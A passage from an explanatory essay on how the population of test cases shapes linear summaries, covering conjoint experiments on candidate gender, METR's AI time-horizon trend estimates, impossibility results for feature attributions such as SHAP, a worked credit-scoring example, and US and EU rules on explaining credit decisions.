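They reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of candidates. The candidates had 13 attributes, which allow almost ten million different profiles. Because the experimenters drew each attribute independently, Republican candidates were as likely as Democrats to be pro-choice or to favor cutting defence spending. With these uniform profiles, being a woman had the following effects on the chance of being chosen:

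| Office sought | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| President or Congress | −1.25 | −2.36 to −0.19 |
| President | −2.42 | −3.96 to −0.88 |
| Congress | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |

Ono and Burden concluded that voters discriminate against women mainly in presidential elections. De la Cuesta and colleagues then averaged over profiles that resembled the members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. With this average, Republican women running for Congress were at a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The researchers attribute the original finding of no effect for congressional candidates to the many unrealistic profiles. For presidential candidates, the results were similar with realistic and uniform profile distributions.

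As in the on-off designs, a new profile distribution changes the AMCE of gender only if the effect of gender depends on the other attributes. Among presidential candidates, the effect of gender hardly depended on them.

The most direct solution is to draw the invented profiles from the target distribution. Researchers who know only how common each attribute is can draw each one separately at its target frequency. This works if attributes interact only in pairs. The effect of gender then has the form a + Σbₖzₖ, where the zₖ are the other attributes, and its average is a + ΣbₖE[zₖ], which doesn't depend on how those attributes combine. If the experiment is already over, researchers can fit a regression with interactions and average its coefficients over the target profiles, though the estimates will be less precise.

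The target population can be hypothetical. In another reanalysis, de la Cuesta and colleagues compared imaginary settings in which voters knew a little, a moderate amount or a lot about the candidates. The original study had found that sharing a voter's party mattered less when the voter had more information. In the reanalysis, most of this reduction came from two pieces of information, the candidates' positions on abortion and deficit spending.

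### When a language model makes the choices

The same design can describe the choices of a language model. An auditor could give a recruitment model pairs of invented applicants and regress its choices on their attributes. Suppose being a woman raises an applicant's chance of selection by 4 percentage points for nursing jobs and lowers it by 4 points for engineering jobs. If the invented applications are split evenly between the two jobs, the AMCE is zero and the auditor reports no gender effect. At a company where 80 percent of applications are for engineering and the rest are for nursing, the AMCE is −2.4 points.

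Since the auditor can query the model again, it makes sense to repeat the experiment with profiles based on each company's actual applicants and to report the effect separately for each type of job.

Profile distributions also matter when researchers test whether a language model can stand in for human respondents. Suppose people's choices show the effects of +4 and −4 above, while the model ignores gender. With uniform profiles, both have an AMCE of zero, so the model appears to match the people. With 80 percent engineering applications, the people's AMCE is −2.4 and the model's is still zero. A match on uniform profiles is therefore weak evidence of a match on realistic ones.

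### Two regressions behind a trend

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates the trend in these horizons using two regressions.

The first is a logistic regression for each model, which predicts success from the logarithm of task length. A March post by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions gives the formula as

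P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In that version, models attempted about 230 tasks, typically eight times each. The tasks came from about 80 families, and METR reduced the weight of each task in a large family so that similar tasks wouldn't dominate. Setting the probability to 80 percent gives the 80 percent horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, that is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

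The second regression fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons as a function of the models' release dates. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and its reciprocal is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first regression estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding and not an assumption of that regression.

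The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. Time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

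### How dates and tasks change the doubling time

The two regressions have different source populations. The first describes a set of tasks, and the second describes models released over a range of dates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the organisation checked what happened when it changed each of them. It expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and compared the doubling times:

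| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. They lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend it estimates has changed slightly too.

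The date range made a larger difference. The line is steeper for recent models because progress has sped up, just as the best line for the u² risk score is steeper when the data cover only high values of u. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 35 hours with 131 days and more than 80 hours with 89 days. The November estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, though it also reflects newer tasks and models.

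A forecast extends the line to dates with no source data, so reweighting past models can't show whether the line will continue. The forecaster has to decide which part of the past the future will resemble. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this decision in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours because recent progress might be faster.

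Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in March that her forecasts had been much too conservative. The November figure of up to 27 hours can't show whether her guess of 24 was right, because it comes from new and harder tasks and her forecast was about the old ones.

### Why individual horizons are less certain

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much one model's horizon can depend on a few tasks. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the 15 percent of tasks that were public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent.

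Most of the drop came from a small group of public machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of attempts, while its predecessor succeeded in 0 to 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can matter, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

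*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of an earlier version, which had only 14 tasks in an important range of lengths, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. It adds that developers could train on tasks like METR's cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks. A model's horizon might then grow faster on METR's tasks than on other work, even if the developers trained it this way for commercial reasons and not to improve its ranking.

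The shape of the logistic curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR tried counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only improve the model's record, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two parameters, and a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50 percent. Counting those failures as successes made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

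For the same reason, doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon, as METR (2026) noted in January. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are two points on one fitted curve, so they aren't independent evidence about a model's reliability. In METR's tests, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

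Nguyen and Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the relationship between log task length and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the trend since 2023 may be steep because models were crossing the flat range.

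That can't explain the growth since early 2025. In METR's January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Both are above the flat range, and the increase means the horizon doubled about every four months, or slightly faster.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Task lengths are estimates. METR usually averages the times of people who completed a task, but for 29 percent of the 228 tasks it relied on an expert's judgement. METR found that 80 percent of individual completion times are within about a factor of three of the true length. Its rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 36 percent.

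*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through both regressions. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

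Multiplying every task's length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor. This adds a constant to the horizon's logarithm, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

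### From test tasks to real work

People who use time horizons often care about ordinary work, which differs from METR's tasks in content and in how people judge success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that its original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR assesses their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Moving to a stricter standard is a conditional shift, because the same model can get a different result on the same task.

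Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons based on METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmarks that favor tasks that software can grade.

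The exact ratios are uncertain because he estimated the METR-based horizons from scores on a different index of AI capability. Large gaps between test tasks and internal work wouldn't make METR's measurements wrong, because its first regression describes success on METR's own tasks and scoring, which differ from the tasks and standards in a company's records.

If real work were always harder by the same factor, the two trends would have the same doubling time. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's current rate, so a longer series of internal measurements would be a much better test of whether the doubling times differ.

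## Deciding with a linear summary

People use linear summaries to choose a language model, approve a scoring system or tell an applicant why a lender rejected them. A summary can be good enough for one of these decisions and misleading for another.

### Four uses and what each needs

| Use | What has to hold in the target population | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a model's outputs on similar cases | Fidelity | Compare the line with the model on new cases |
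| Giving reasons to an affected person | Stable coefficients | Refit on other samples and reference groups |
| Advising what to change | Correct effects of changes | Change the input and query the model again |
| Comparing or approving models | A stable order | Repeat the comparison on target cases |

The u² risk score shows how a line can pass one of these checks and fail another. For applicants spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and explains 94 percent of the variance in the score, so it predicts scores fairly well. But it gives poor advice, because it implies that using 0.2 less of a credit limit always lowers the score by 0.2. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 actually lowers the score by 0.32, while going from 0.2 to zero lowers it by only 0.04.

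The same line can mislead someone comparing lenders. Suppose a rival lender's score is 0.9u. Its slope is 0.9 and the line's is 1, so the rival looks slightly more lenient about credit use. But among applicants with u below 0.5, the best line for the u² score has a slope of 0.5, so the rival is stricter.

Reasons need stable coefficients because a person who hears that a factor counted against them will expect it to count against similar people too. Correlated inputs make it difficult to keep coefficients stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the inputs differently. A lender can avoid the problem by leaving some pairs unordered. For example, it could report "late payments" as one factor instead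 of deciding whether the number or the percentage of late accounts mattered more.

Coefficients are a weak basis for approving a model. Blattner and colleagues showed that a lender can match the coefficients a regulator dictates and keep the rest of its preferred model. A regulator learns more from the model's outputs on cases from the target distribution.

### Why an attribution can miss the effect of a change

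Attribution methods such as SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs, and people often read the results as advice about what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing if the model is flexible and the method has two common properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over a baseline, such as a background sample.
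- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

A made-up example shows why these properties don't help with advice. An applicant uses a fraction u = 0.8 of their credit limit, and the baseline applicants are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. Each of three risk models depends only on u and consists of two straight pieces that meet at u = 0.6.

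| Model | Score at u = 0, 0.6 and 1 | Attribution to u | Change in score if u falls from 0.8 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.09 | 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 | +0.09 | +0.05 |

All three models give this applicant a score of 0.5, and their scores each average 0.41 across the baseline, so by completeness the attribution must be +0.09. If the applicant concluded that using less credit would lower the score, they would be right about model A and wrong about the other two.

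The baseline average depends on how the model behaves everywhere, so a flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Because attributions are linear, adding separate functions of income or age to these scores would leave the attribution to u at +0.09, so the argument also applies to models with more inputs.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only an input's attribution and has to answer a yes-or-no question about how the output responds to that input near a given case. Let a be the lowest chance of a correct answer among models for which the answer is yes, and b the lowest chance among models for which it is no. Then

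a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering yes gives 1 + 0, so the attribution adds nothing to this guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse (working out whether a person should raise or lower an input to get a better result) and to finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore.

The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes in question, which a single training example can satisfy. It also requires a type of model that can combine any local behaviour with straight pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

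Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions work well on ordinary models, even though a and b are worst cases. The first comes from the simple models axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both on the direction of the effect and on whether the input mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

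The mistake can affect important decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule can have a large effect and still receive an attribution of zero.

### Querying the model for the stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and querying the model to answer it. To find out whether a model responds to an input, an analyst chooses a range for the input and the smallest change in output that matters, then queries the model at random points in that range. If the model's slope has a known limit, a large change in output at one point means the output also changes at nearby points, so random queries will probably detect it.

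Suppose the slope is at most 1, the input may move by 0.05, and a change of 0.01 in the output matters. A dozen queries then have more than a 90 percent chance of detecting such a change. If ten inputs can move together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the task takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A boosted-tree credit model's score has jumps, so its slope is unbounded and the guarantee doesn't apply. But with the other inputs fixed, the score changes only at a finite number of cut-offs, which a lender can check one by one. When giving advice, the lender should also vary together any inputs that would change together. For example, closing a credit card affects both the number of accounts and the share of the credit limit in use.

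Attributions still have narrower uses. They correctly describe the effects of changing an input if the model is linear. For very small changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input, although Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even then. A complete attribution also correctly divides the gap between one prediction and the baseline average among the inputs. In the example, +0.09 is the correct attribution for all three models. Such an attribution can help explain why a score is above average if the baseline is a sensible comparison.

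The experiments give little support for using attributions to choose which inputs to query, because the size of a SHAP value was a poor guide to which inputs mattered. Anyone who can query the model has little reason to infer the effect of a change from an attribution.

### From a coefficient to a decision

Many decisions depend on whether a coefficient is above or below some value. The sensitivity measures from earlier sections can then help an analyst decide whether the source data are enough:

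1. Write down the action and the threshold c at which it would change.
2. Find the smallest shift that takes the coefficient to c. The s-value does this for c = 0, and the same tilting method works for any other value. To first order, the required shift is (β̂ − c)/σ, where σ is the sandwich standard error multiplied by √n.
3. Compare it with κ, the typical size of the shifts between past samples. A random shift of that size moves the coefficient by about κσ.
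4. If past shifts would rarely carry the coefficient past c, act on it.
5. Otherwise, query the model on target inputs. If the outcome is a real event and not a model's output, collect outcomes from the target population.

The threshold for "rare enough" in step 4 depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bank can accept more risk when a decision is easy to reverse.

The same steps work for comparing two models, with the difference between their scores as the coefficient and c = 0. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were almost tied, so their comparison would fail even without a shift.

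### An invented case from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are made up. A bank's credit model gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100. The bank worries that the model scores people with irregular incomes too high. It decides to send them to a human reviewer if the model scores them at least 2 points higher, on average, than applicants who match them on four other inputs. The threshold is c = 2.

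An analyst fits a regression to the scores of 10,000 past applicants. The coefficient on irregular income is 3.0, with a sandwich standard error of 0.15. The estimate is more than six standard errors above the threshold, so an analyst who considered only sampling error would recommend the reviews.

Multiplying 0.15 by √10,000 gives σ = 15. The coefficient has to fall by 1 point to reach the threshold, so the required shift is 1/15, or 0.067. The KL divergence is then about 0.067²/2 = 0.0022, the same as when a group grows from 50 to 53.3 percent of the population. A very small shift in the worst direction could therefore change the decision.

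The bank has samples of 10,000 applicants from each of several earlier years. The root-mean-square difference in average inputs from one year to the next was 0.052 standard deviations, which gives κ = 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. A typical yearly shift would move the coefficient by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, or 0.76 with sampling error included.

Under the random-shift model, next year's coefficient has about a 10 percent chance of being below 2. For next year's applicants in the same region, the bank might reasonably act on the estimate, since an unnecessary review costs little. The bank can check κ by scoring the earlier years' files with the current model and refitting the line to each year. If the coefficients differ by much more than 0.75 points, κ is too small.

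But the bank is about to expand into a new region, where it has 8,000 applications. Their average inputs differ from the source's by 0.12 standard deviations, more than twice the usual yearly difference. After allowing for sampling error, κ is 0.119, and the calibrated 95 percent interval for the new region's coefficient is

3.0 ± 1.96 × 15 × √(1/10,000 + 0.119²),

or about −0.5 to 6.5. The source data can't settle the decision and don't even determine the coefficient's sign. The expansion is also a deliberate change, which the random-shift model describes poorly, so even this wide interval may be too narrow.

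Since the bank has the model, it can score the 8,000 applications and refit the line. The new coefficient is 1.4, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 1.7. The whole interval is below 2, so under its rule the bank doesn't need the extra reviews in the new region.

If the bank had wanted to know about actual defaults instead of the model's scores, it would have had to lend to people in the new region and wait to see who defaulted. With the same σ, it would have needed outcomes for about 2,500 borrowers before a coefficient of 1.4 was two standard errors below the threshold.

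### What US law requires

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also says that a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

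The commentary accepts comparing an applicant with either those who just passed or all applicants, but the two comparisons can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. The larger shortfall is in income if applicants who just passed average 30 and 16, but in length of residence if all applicants average 25 and 18. A lender could lawfully use either comparison, although it can also list both factors.

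The lender may calculate these averages while developing the system, so they can come from a population that differs from its current applicants. The regulation and the commentary require an accurate account of one decision, but they don't require a lender to check whether the reasons would change with a newer sample, another reference group or a retrained model. A linear summary fitted to the whole population can still give an inaccurate account if it omits a factor that mattered for the applicant, so a lender should work from the actual model and the applicant's own file.

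These duties remain in place in late 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises two rules from April and May 2026 that changed other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of discrimination, and lists no change to these notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* explains that the circular concerned the duties of lenders that use AI. Its withdrawal doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the regulation.

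Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors. Correcting the data helps when an input is wrong but not when a coefficient is unstable.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, people can already request an explanation under data-protection law. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and that the company responsible must explain the method it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data were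 used and how. Like the US rules, this standard concerns the decision the company made, not whether the explanation would hold for a different population.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that people can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects or affect people in a similarly significant way, and it doesn't include any test of stability. It covers most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

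It is less clear when this right takes practical effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The regulation didn't amend Article 86, which depends on that classification, so a rejected borrower may find the right hard to use before then.

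The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under this wording, a private lender that keeps an older credit model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, even if its applicants change greatly. It would still have to explain its automated decisions under data-protection law.
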